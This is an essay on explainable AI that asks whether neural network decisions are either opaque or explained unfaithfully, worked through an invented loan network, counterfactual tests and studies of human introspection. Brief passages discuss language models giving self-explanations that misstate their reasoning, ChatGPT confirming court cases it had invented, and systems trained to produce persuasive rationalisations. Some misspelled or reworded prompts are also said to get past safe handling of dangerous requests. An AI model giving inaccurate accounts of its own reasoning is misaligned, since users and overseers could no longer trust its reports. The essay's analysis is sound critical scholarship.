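# Opaque Neural Decisions and Unfaithful Explanations: Must Users of AI Have One or the Other?

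## Neural decisions, explanations and the difference between plausible and faithful

An artificial neural network is a computing system that turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output by doing arithmetic with numbers it has learned from examples. Neural networks run today's chatbots and image recognisers, and lenders, courts and carmakers use AI systems of various kinds to score borrowers, assess defendants for bail and steer vehicles. People affected by a decision often want to know the reasons for it, and the field of explainable AI tries to provide them. This is difficult because the numbers inside a network do not correspond to reasons as people state them. An explanation in words is therefore always a kind of translation, which can be wrong.

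### How a network reaches a decision

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for a given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes on its examples. In an image network, the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, though no programmer wrote the weights or chose those patterns.

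Take an invented lender whose network is small enough to print. It has two inputs: *x*, the applicant's yearly income in tens of thousands, and *p*, which is 1 for someone living in postcode A and 0 for someone in postcode B. The middle layer has two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 2*p*)

*h*₂ = max(0, 0.5*x* + 2*p* − 1)

The "max" replaces any negative result with zero. Networks commonly use this step to represent more than straight-line relationships. The output is *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the lender approves the loan if it is more than 1. For an applicant who earns 30,000 and lives in postcode A, *x* is 3 and *p* is 1. The activation is (1, 2.5) and the output is −1.5, so the lender refuses the loan.

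Neither the 2.5 nor the 1 stands for a concept we have a name for. Each blends income and address in proportions that happened to fit past loans. Researchers call this kind of computation subsymbolic because it runs on learned numerical patterns that have no fixed human-readable meaning. This hardly matters in a network this small, because anyone can redo the sum with a pencil. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) suggests a strict test of transparency, roughly that a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A language model with billions of weights fails this test by a wide margin.

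A neural network's decisions remain opaque even with full access to its weights. A regulator with that access can rerun any decision exactly and print every activation, and each line of the printout will be true. Telling a refused applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" also gives a true reason for the refusal, but it explains about as much as "because I said so" explains to a child. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue that a practical explanation must bear on the purpose of the question, leave the hearer able to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. The printout is true, but it does not meet the first two conditions.

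Decisions made by a program that applies written rules are easier to explain. If the program refuses an applicant under the line "refuse when income is below 35,000", the applicant already understands the rule's terms, and the rule is the cause of the refusal. Early expert systems ran on rules of this kind and explained a decision by showing users the rules behind it. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), even this proved inadequate, and developers began to add arguments for why a decision was sensible.

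Rules don't guarantee that anyone can follow the whole model, either. Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact network. The usual definition of an interpretable model, as *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) states it, therefore requires a design that makes the decision logic explicit and keeps it small enough for a human to handle.

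### Plausible and faithful

For a large network, the usual substitute is a post-hoc explanation, which comes from a process other than the one that made the decision. That process might be a statistical procedure that scores the inputs, a simpler model that imitates the network, or a second network that generates sentences. Lipton describes one model that learns which actions to take in a game and another that learns to put the first one's strategy into words. Training pushes the second model towards explanations that human players have given, so its sentences will tend to sound like a good player's reasons, but nothing in the training checks whether they match what the first model computed. Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, make a similar complaint about explanations that draw on a store of expert knowledge with no link to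 the network's workings, because these show what the network should have learned, which may not be what it did learn.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept conflating two distinct qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Either quality can occur without the other. A recent thesis on language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still defines faithfulness by reference to their paper. An unfaithful explanation misstates the cause of the model's decision. Critics sometimes call such explanations fake, though the term "unfaithful" implies no intent to deceive.

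The difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters to people who rely on explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

The judge also cannot spot the problem by reading carefully. People who understood the model well enough to check its explanation would not have needed one, so people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility. In an early experiment consistent with this, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared how well five explanation methods helped people predict a model's outputs, and found that users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped.

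An explanation that helps users perform better isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their performance would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what drove the answer.

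Faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation shorter than the computation has to omit something, and a determined critic can usually find an input for which that omission makes the explanation inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, perhaps only for one task or a set of similar inputs. They apply the same standard to models said to be interpretable by design, because that claim also has to be checked.

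More recently, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defined an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another in producing the decision. It need not report every internal computation. This standard is more definite and more usable, though importance is itself a matter of degree.

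Researchers agree less about what an explanation is. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that only 11% contained a formal definition of their goal. They consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but rarely sufficient. For example, a perfectly faithful explanation that tells a loan applicant she would have been approved if she were younger is no use to her.

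### Cause, justification and prediction

Some of the confusion arises because someone who asks "why?" may want any of three things. An applicant refused a loan may want the cause, meaning whatever in her application and in the network produced the refusal. She may want a justification, an argument that the refusal was right. Or she may want to predict how the lender will decide the next application, whether her own after a pay rise or her neighbour's.

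*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as showing why a decision is good, which need not involve describing how anyone reached it. Suppose the applicant has missed payments on two other loans. That might be an excellent reason to refuse her, but it played no part in the refusal because the invented network never received her payment history. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), justification concerns the use of the model as a whole, specifically whether the process is fair, follows the community's rules, rests on legitimate considerations and is reliable. Developers and the authorities that use the model should be the ones to show that it is reliable, since applicants can hardly be expected to have the statistics. A lender could therefore justify its use of a network without explaining any particular refusal, and it could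 also explain a refusal completely and reveal in doing so that the refusal was indefensible.

A user can likewise predict a decision without knowing its cause. A broker who has watched a hundred applications from postcode A fail can correctly predict the next failure without knowing what happens inside the network. But someone who does know the cause of a decision ought to be able to say what would have changed it. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, accordingly define a model as intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably alter that response. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same idea to testing explanations, on the principle that a faithful one should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs.

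The principle works better for catching bad explanations than for certifying good ones. An explanation that gives no help with nearby cases is suspect, but one that helps may still be only a good rule of thumb, like the broker's.

Which of the three a person needs depends on what she wants to do. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, say an explanation could help someone in the applicant's position understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result. Contesting the decision relies on justification, and changing the result relies on prediction. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that she may not need a faithful explanation if she only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

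### Testing an explanation on a refused loan

The applicant who earns 30,000 and lives in postcode A is refused and told that her income was too low. This explanation is plausible because 30,000 is a modest income and people know that lenders consider income. A counterfactual test changes an input and checks whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. The two changes below leave everything else the same.

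| Income | Postcode | Network's output | Lender's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 | A | −1.5 | Refuse |
| 40,000 | A | −1 | Refuse |
| 30,000 | B | 2.5 | Approve |

If the sentence meant that another 10,000 would have secured the loan, the second row refutes it. If it meant that 30,000 is too little for anybody, the third row refutes it, because there the same income was enough. But it could also have made the more guarded claim that 30,000 is too low *for someone in postcode A* and that some larger income would be enough. These trials cannot rule that out, and in this case the weights show that it is true. The lender approves applicants from postcode A once they earn more than 80,000, and those from postcode B once they earn more than 10,000.

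So income did affect the decision. The sentence is still unfaithful by the standard of Barez and colleagues, because it leaves out the postcode, which determined the decision at her income.

Vague explanations pass tests that precise ones would fail. Wachter and colleagues propose a format that is easier to check. In their example, an applicant learns that the lender refused her because her income was £30,000 and would have made an offer if it had been £45,000. The general form is that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and would have returned *p*′ if they had had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with all other variables constant. Ideally, the change in values is the smallest that would produce *p*′. Such a statement describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out the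 system's internal logic, because it is extremely hard to convey millions of interacting variables to a layperson.

A counterfactual explanation still leaves much of the model's behaviour unstated. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that increasing an input need not always move a model's decision in the same direction. The model might favour people with two to four years in their current job over those with five or more, so that an applicant who exceeds the recommended value is refused again. More debt might count against her at one income and for her at a higher one. Inputs that the explanation never mentions can also count against her. If she changes jobs to raise her income, she resets her length of employment, which the model may also be using.

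The test shows that the postcode made a difference for the invented applicant at her income, but not why. The postcode may be a proxy for local default rates or for the district's ethnic make-up, and no number of further trials would settle whether a lender ought to use it.

The two income thresholds are themselves a post-hoc explanation. Someone worked them out afterwards from the weights, and they reproduce every decision the network can make without mentioning either of the two neurons. An explanation can therefore come from outside the deciding process and omit all of its intermediate steps without misstating what mattered. It is much less clear whether such a short and accurate explanation exists for a network with billions of weights. Weld and Bansal see a general tension between concise explanations and accurate ones, and ask how a user can trust that a simplified account isn't hiding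 something important.

Critics of purely neural systems argue for the pessimistic answer, that users face a dilemma. In their view, a neural network decides by arithmetic that users cannot read as reasons, so users must either go without an explanation or accept one that is made afterwards by other means and does not give the real cause.

It makes sense to weigh each kind of evidence on this separately, because each can show different things. A proof can establish what a whole class of explanation methods cannot do, but not how often the failure occurs in practice. Tests on a particular model can show that the reasons it gives are false, but they reveal little about other models. Experiments with users measure how explanations affect people's decisions, but an explanation can make those decisions better or worse whether or not it is true.

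## The argument that a purely neural system must be opaque or misleading

Critics seldom set this dilemma out step by step, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. It is easier to test as a list of premises, in wording that most of them could accept:

1. A neural network reaches its decision by arithmetic on learned numbers that have no fixed human-readable meaning.
2. A person can understand a decision only through an account that is short enough to follow and uses concepts she has or can learn.
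3. So any account of the decision that a person can understand is a translation, and some process other than the deciding one has to produce it.
4. Such a translation does not give the real cause of the decision.
5. So users must either go without an explanation they can understand or accept an unfaithful one.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which has a strong and a weak form. On the strong form, no account of a network's decision can be both faithful and understandable. On the weak form, such accounts may exist, but current methods do not reliably produce them.

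If the strong form is meant to cover every network, a single good explanation would refute it, and the invented lender's two income thresholds are a good explanation. So the problem can't be neural computation as such. A defender of the strong form has to appeal to something that large networks have and the lender's network lacks, presumably complexity. The example doesn't affect the weak form, because one success doesn't show how often explanation methods succeed.

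The first premise is also uncertain. It holds for the lender's two neurons, but it is unclear whether it holds for larger patterns of activity. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe "circuits" in language models, which are groups of components that together carry out a recognisable task. One circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to …" with "Mary". These circuits often fail when the wording changes slightly. Still, if a network contains parts with recognisable tasks, an explanation could report what those parts did, which would be better than guessing from outside the network.

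### Whether a faithful account is impossible

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) defends the strong form most explicitly. He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He is mainly concerned with a superintelligent system working in novel and unrestricted domains, and he grants that a program playing tic-tac-toe is fully explainable.

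His main example, a much more ordinary one, is a network that assesses mortgage applications on a hundred features. An explanation that listed all hundred, along with the network's weights, would be accurate but useless. One that named only the top one or two would be readable, but the rest also contributed, and without them the decision could have been different.

Whether a short explanation of a loan decision is misleading depends on the applicant. Suppose she has just gone bankrupt, and no realistic change in the other features would get her the loan. An explanation that mentions only the bankruptcy omits 98 numbers that entered the sum, but it doesn't misstate what decided her case. For a borderline applicant, dozens of small contributions might together decide the result, and then a two-feature explanation would be false. The example makes it plausible that some decisions have no short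 faithful explanation, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Yampolskiy also has a general argument that treats explanation as a kind of data compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the complete model but keep everything relevant to the decision, so he compares it to lossless compression, which produces a shorter file from which the original can be recovered exactly. No method can losslessly shorten every file. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, including the empty one, so at least one string of length *N* cannot have a shorter string of its own.

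The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish his conclusion. It guarantees that some strings can't be compressed, but not that the decisions of trained networks are among them. Incompressible strings have no exploitable patterns, whereas training is a search for patterns. There is also some reason to think that large networks are bigger than they need to be. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, mentions the "lottery ticket hypothesis", according to which a large untrained network is likely to contain a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. Lossless compression of the model is also the wrong standard for an explanation of one refusal, because the explanation needn't allow anyone to reconstruct the whole model.

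Yampolskiy also points out that although any neural network can in principle be converted into an enormous decision tree made only of "if" statements, people could read that tree without being able to understand it. Lipton makes the same point about unwieldy rule lists, on a smaller scale. If complexity is the obstacle, a symbolic system of the same size would also be hard to understand, which weakens the argument that the problem is specific to neural systems.

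He then argues that people would be unable to understand some accurate explanations. He treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it was correct. A chess program might explain why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. Other proofs could be too long or too difficult for any human to follow. But the chess proof justifies the sacrifice without showing how the program came to choose it.

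A related worry is that explanations must discard more detail as models grow, because users can take in only so much information before it overwhelms them, as Sarkar notes. But he also gives a good reason not to panic about this. Physicists can model many aspects of flowing water with equations that ignore its particles, and these equations work as well for a lake as for a bathtub, even though the lake contains far more molecules. Discarding detail is a problem only if the detail makes a difference at the level of the question, which is why Sarkar calls a model's parameters and activations "neither necessary nor sufficient" for explanation.

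In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for a different reason that explanations "must be wrong", using "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original. A perfect imitation would equal the original, she reasons, so nobody would need the original. She recommends using an interpretable model from the start, which she believes is often just as accurate.

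This is excellent advice for the invented lender, since anyone who has the two thresholds no longer needs the network. But that is a reason to replace the network, and it doesn't show that the thresholds are wrong. The argument also has much less force for explanations of single decisions. A true statement of what decided one refusal can't replace the network, because it doesn't cover the next applicant. A million decisions might each have a short, true explanation even if no short model could make all of them.

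None of these arguments establishes the strong form for the networks that lenders or hospitals use. They support only the much weaker claim that some decisions of some networks likely have no short explanation.

### Agreement with the model is not enough

The weak form of the argument is harder to dismiss. Rudin points out that an explanation model that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and she thinks this is enough to undermine trust in both models.

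Part of this problem is easy to fix. If a lender explains 1,000 decisions with a simpler model that agrees with the network on 900, it can run both models on every applicant and withhold the explanation in the 100 cases where they differ. The other 900 explanations may still be misleading, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and comparing their answers won't reveal this.

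Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but don't explicitly use race. Because race correlates with both in the data she has worked with, an explanation model could imitate the predictions fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black", even though the original model doesn't compute its predictions that way. She thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

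She suggests that researchers call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The name matters because a summary of how refusals vary with income can be true and useful to a regulator, but it becomes misleading when the lender gives it to an applicant as the reason she was refused.

An explanation can also be correct but leave out what matters. Saliency maps highlight the regions of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows a photograph for which the map supporting the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map supporting "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly show which pixels the network used, but they don't indicate why the network would produce one label rather than the other.

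Language models raise the problem in a different form, because they will explain themselves if asked. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these self-explanations have no special authority. When a user asks why a model gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on something like the weights or activations that produced the answer. If that information isn't available to the second run, he argues, the explanation cannot reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help. He coins the word "exoplanation" for the result, because it comes from outside the process it describes.

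He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and ChatGPT said they were and could be found in legal databases.

Sarkar is surely right that a self-explanation is another output and deserves no more trust than the first, but it may still be true. The broker correctly predicted refusals in postcode A without access to the network. The second run may also have some access to the network's earlier computation. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the computation for each new word draws on results already computed for earlier words in the same conversation. Experiments would have to show whether a model uses any of these results to report on itself.

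He also draws the line in an odd place, because he counts LIME as a genuine explanation of a mechanism. LIME makes small changes to one input, records how the output shifts and fits a simple linear equation to the results. According to his own earlier paper, it is designed to work without looking inside the model. If LIME qualifies, then access to the internals can't be what separates real explanations from fake ones. A better criterion is probably whether the explanation depends on the model's behaviour, so that a model that decided differently would get a different explanation. Rudin would reject much of what LIME produces, so the two critics disagree about which explanations are misleading.

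Some critics expect that demanding explanations will make this worse. People are good at inventing sensible reasons for decisions they made by intuition, and engineers who must explain a network's decisions may train systems to do the same. Such a system would have far more precedents to draw on than any human, so it could build a case for almost any decision, and a refused applicant would find that case very hard to rebut.

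This is a prediction about incentives. It assumes only that persuasive explanations are easier and more rewarding to produce than faithful ones, not that faithful ones are impossible. How likely it is depends on how people grade explanations. If developers train a system on whether readers find its reasons convincing, it will learn to give convincing reasons, whether or not they are faithful. If regulators instead run counterfactual tests, a system that can rationalise any decision should do badly, because reasons that fit every decision don't help predict what it will decide when its inputs change.

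### Science also explains with false models

Philosophers have questioned whether a false element in an explanation is a defect. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the critics' case as the "rationalization objection." According to this objection, explanation models compute something different from the original model, they match its outputs imperfectly, and a model with both faults probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two claims but rejects the third.

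His main comparison is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure *P* and volume *V* to its quantity *n* and temperature *T*, with *R* a constant. The law assumes that molecules never attract one another, which is false of every real gas. At low pressure and high temperature the attraction hardly affects the result, so a student learns something true from the false assumption, namely that she can ignore the attraction under those conditions. People still learn about gases from this law even though a more accurate equation exists.

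Fleisher argues that LIME can work in the same way. Its linear equation is easy to grasp. It assigns zero influence to features that barely matter, which marks them as irrelevant. It also considers only small changes to the input, which are often the ones an applicant could make. He compares this last distortion to a biological model of why vampire bats share food, which assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Those assumptions leave out real causes to highlight the one the biologist is studying.

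The comparison refutes the claim that any falsehood ruins an explanation, but it doesn't show that LIME's falsehoods are harmless. Chemists can tell when the gas law's falsehoods are harmless because they have measured when the law fails and by how much. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP (a method that uses game theory to divide credit for an output among the inputs) often disagree about which features mattered most. He also concedes that successful uses of such methods "may (or may not) be relatively rare". He concludes only that no objection of principle rules them out. This answers the strong form of the argument well but leaves the weak form largely unanswered.

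He also limits his own defence. Someone who loses a loan, a job or her freedom is owed the true moral reasons for the decision. A lender fails an applicant if it tells her that her income was too low when something else drove the decision, even if that makes for an elegant simplification.

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) tries to separate good distortions from deceptive ones. Her example of a bad one is a Dutch government health institute's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the five-kilometre limit. Unlike the distortion in the gas law, which makes no difference to the answer, this one distorted what people wanted to know.

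For AI, Sullivan turns this into tests. Let *b* be the original model and *e* the explanation model. One test requires the two to agree on every input:

*b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for all *x*

Another requires that the features which the explanation treats as irrelevant really are. If *X* is the full set of features and *Y* is any group of supposedly irrelevant ones, removing *Y* must leave the decision unchanged:

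*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*)

The explanation "your income was too low" fails the second test. It implies that the invented applicant's postcode was irrelevant, but removing the postcode by setting *p* to 0 gets her the loan.

The tester has to decide what counts as removing a feature, and the result can depend on that choice. In the same example, the network receives *p* = 0 for postcode B. For an approved applicant who earns 30,000 and lives there, setting *p* to 0 changes nothing, so an explanation that ignores her postcode passes the test, even though the network would have refused her in postcode A.

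A looser version requires only that a test hold with some minimum probability. Sullivan thinks this may suit a developer looking for bugs, but a rejected applicant wants the actual reason, not the most probable one. On the first test, Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model. She knew of no experiment that had run the second test. She concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are all prone to fail as idealisations. Counterfactual statements are at least true of the model, but someone has to select a few from the many available, and the selection can mislead.

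She adds that physicists generally know where the gas law's distortions lie, while a loan applicant has no idea where LIME's are. This seems to me the most damaging point against the comparison with physics, or at least against using it with the public.

### Symbols inside the system or only at its surface

In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024) accept the dilemma. They write that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable", and conclude that any reasoning that needs explaining should run on explicit, human-readable knowledge. They would keep machine learning for jobs such as motor control and low-level perception, since nobody needs an explanation of how a robot keeps its balance. They also accept unexplained systems for translation and web search, and as aids to experts who know the tool's weaknesses. They object to unexplained systems that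 act on their own where mistakes have serious consequences.

The words "will remain" go beyond the paper's evidence. The paper offers no proof, and the criticism it cites concerns the post-hoc methods of its day. The proposed division of labour also moves part of the problem to the learned module. Suppose a robot is looking for lost keys, and its learned vision module mistakes a bottle opener for them. The rule-based part will faithfully report that it stopped searching because it had found the keys, but that report won't explain why the vision module made the mistake.

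Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, ask for much less. They leave open whether a capable system needs symbols for its internal reasoning and require them only where it communicates with people. They see two alternatives. People could learn the machine's internal representations, or the two sides could exchange raw material such as highlighted images and recordings of movement, but such exchanges are exhausting for anything complicated. The symbols must be ones people already understand, because there is no particular reason to expect a learning system's own abstractions to match ours.

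This proposal accepts that explanations are translations and tries to manage the errors. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation approximates the real decision process, that the link between a word and the machine's data is "noisy at best", and that the shared vocabulary will usually lack some concept that mattered. If a lender's network responds to a pattern of spending that nobody has named, an explanation limited to "income", "debt" and "address" will have to describe the pattern as one of those. A well-designed system could instead report that no available concept accounts for the decision, and people could then try to learn a new one. This would tell users more than silence would, without giving them a false reason, provided that the system can detect when its vocabulary is inadequate.

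Both proposals assume that a symbol represents what its label names. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, disputes this. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The mathematics doesn't use the labels that make the diagram seem transparent, so replacing them all with random strings would not change the model's behaviour. Finding out whether a node labelled "tree" really tracks trees takes the same work as finding out what an unlabelled neuron tracks. The label may even do harm by making people think they have already done that work.

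The point applies even to a simple lending rule. Suppose a lender's rule is "refuse when income is below 35,000", but the "income" field actually holds last month's deposits multiplied by twelve. A teacher who was on unpaid leave that month is refused and told that her income is too low. The rule did cause the refusal, but the explanation is misleading because the field doesn't show her actual annual income.

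Wentworth's argument is weaker for small systems. A reader who reviewed the post called its title too strong, because a model with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than one with 5,000, although models with a trillion or a quadrillion are both unintelligible. Somebody at the lender can find out in an afternoon what the income field contains, but nobody can do that for every node of a model that learned billions of them from data. Small symbolic systems therefore keep a real advantage, but their labels still need checking.

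A symbolic description can also be informative about a system that contains no symbols. Griffiths and colleagues rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves and what a good solution looks like, and the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps and representations it uses. Aerodynamics explains bird flight without mentioning feathers or muscles. In the same way, they argue, learning that a network approximates a particular symbolic system, such as a grammar or a programming language, gives valuable insight into the network's behaviour, even if nothing inside it follows the rules one by one.

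When a language model closes a bracket in code, "because the programming language requires it" is a decent explanation of this kind. It identifies what the output depends on and predicts what the model will do in other programs. But such an explanation works only while the approximation holds. Griffiths and colleagues themselves note that misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone can lead a language model to answer dangerous requests that it would otherwise handle safely. No simple rule about dangerous requests explains those answers, yet people are most likely to ask for an explanation after this sort of surprise.

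### Explaining the answer instead of the machine

A last reply is that most people who ask for an explanation have no interest in the mechanism. Sarkar's example is an employee who says he was late because his bus was cancelled and he had to walk. Nobody expects him to describe what his neurons were doing. In his later paper, he makes the same point about software that writes spreadsheet formulas. The user needs to know what the formula does and whether it is right, and an account of the language model that wrote it would probably confuse her. Although Sarkar denies that language models can explain themselves, he thinks their "exoplanations" can help people evaluate an answer, so long as the interface doesn't present them as accounts of how the model produced the answer.

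This works well for the spreadsheet formula, a mathematical proof or a piece of code, because the user can check the result regardless of what produced it. A refused loan is different because the applicant has no independent way to check that the refusal was correct, and she may be objecting precisely to the lender having considered something it shouldn't have.

The example of the late employee is also less helpful than it first appears. His explanation leaves out his brain, but it still makes a claim about causes. If the bus ran on time and he overslept, his explanation was false, however normal it sounded. Everyday explanations can omit the mechanism and still be true or false. A lender that says "because of your income" makes the same sort of claim, and someone can test it without understanding how the neural network works.

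### The questions that evidence has to settle

With the general impossibility claim in doubt, the argument depends on matters of fact:

- Do people do any better when they explain their own decisions? If they don't, requiring full faithfulness from machines sets a standard that human decision-makers have never met.
- How often do methods that work from outside the network pick the wrong features, and can anyone tell which explanations are the wrong ones?
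- When a language model gives a reason, does changing the thing it names change the answer?
- Do the insides of large networks contain patterns that match human concepts, and does altering such a pattern alter the decision in the way the concept would suggest?
- How much accuracy, if any, does a lender or hospital give up by using a model that people can follow?
- When designers force a network to decide by way of named concepts or rules, do the names stay true to what the system has learned?
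- Do explanations help users to catch a system's mistakes, or do they mostly make people more willing to accept them?

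## What experiments on human self-explanation show

People cannot observe most of what their brains do when they decide. Yampolskiy notes that most of us can't explain how we recognise a face, and he takes this to support his view that every sufficiently complex intelligence makes some decisions it cannot explain. If the reasons people give are also often wrong, the dilemma applies to human decisions as well as to neural networks. Anyone who would reject a network because its explanations are unfaithful would then have to say why loan officers and judges shouldn't be rejected for the same reason.

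Psychologists have checked the reasons people give much as the counterfactual test checked the lender's. They change one thing about a situation, measure whether people's choices change, and compare the result with what people say influenced them.

### Reasons that sound right

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the classic collection of such tests. In its best-known study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. A shopper who praised the weave may have liked it, but all four pairs had the same weave, so it can't explain why she preferred one.

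In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs, such as "ocean-moon", made them more likely to say "Tide" when the experimenters later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

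These results don't identify which people were wrong. Since 10% of students gave the target answer without any cue, roughly half of those who gave it after a cue would probably have given it anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may be a complete explanation. An older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe comes closer to identifying individuals whose explanations were wrong. The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most then thought of making a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had already found to be useless. All of these people said the twirling had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played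 any part.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer "why?" by judging which causes would be plausible, without consulting any memory of how they decided. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders who had never seen the application guessed how such details would affect their own judgments. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

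| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with the true effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Each figure is based on only five details, so the exact values mean little. But the readers were accurate about intelligence and very inaccurate about everything else, and in both cases their reports were close to what a stranger would have guessed. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This test is demanding, and it is a good one to apply to a language model's reports about itself.

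### When people are right about their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their evidence. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They allowed that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that others may have been right that something else mattered more. They also had not ruled out that people could do better in other conditions, for example if an experimenter trained them to observe their thinking or interrupted them mid-decision.

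Nisbett and Wilson also found that some people knew something about their own reasons. In studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, the weight they said they gave each piece of evidence differed seriously from the weight they actually gave it, but almost all the studies found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson expected admissions officers and car mechanics to be reasonably accurate too, because their professions teach explicit rules and correct people who depart from them. In their view, this shows only that experts remember the rules. That hardly matters to a rejected student, because if the officer applied the rule she was taught and cites it, her explanation is faithful whether she got it from introspection or from a manual.

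People also know things about themselves that no observer does, such as what they were paying attention to and what they intended. Nisbett and Wilson call this access to content and distinguish it from access to process. An acquaintance of theirs, asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They objected that he still couldn't say how he had remembered his uncle's name. The objection is fair, but he had reported an intermediate step, and most users never get a true report of the intermediate steps from a neural network.

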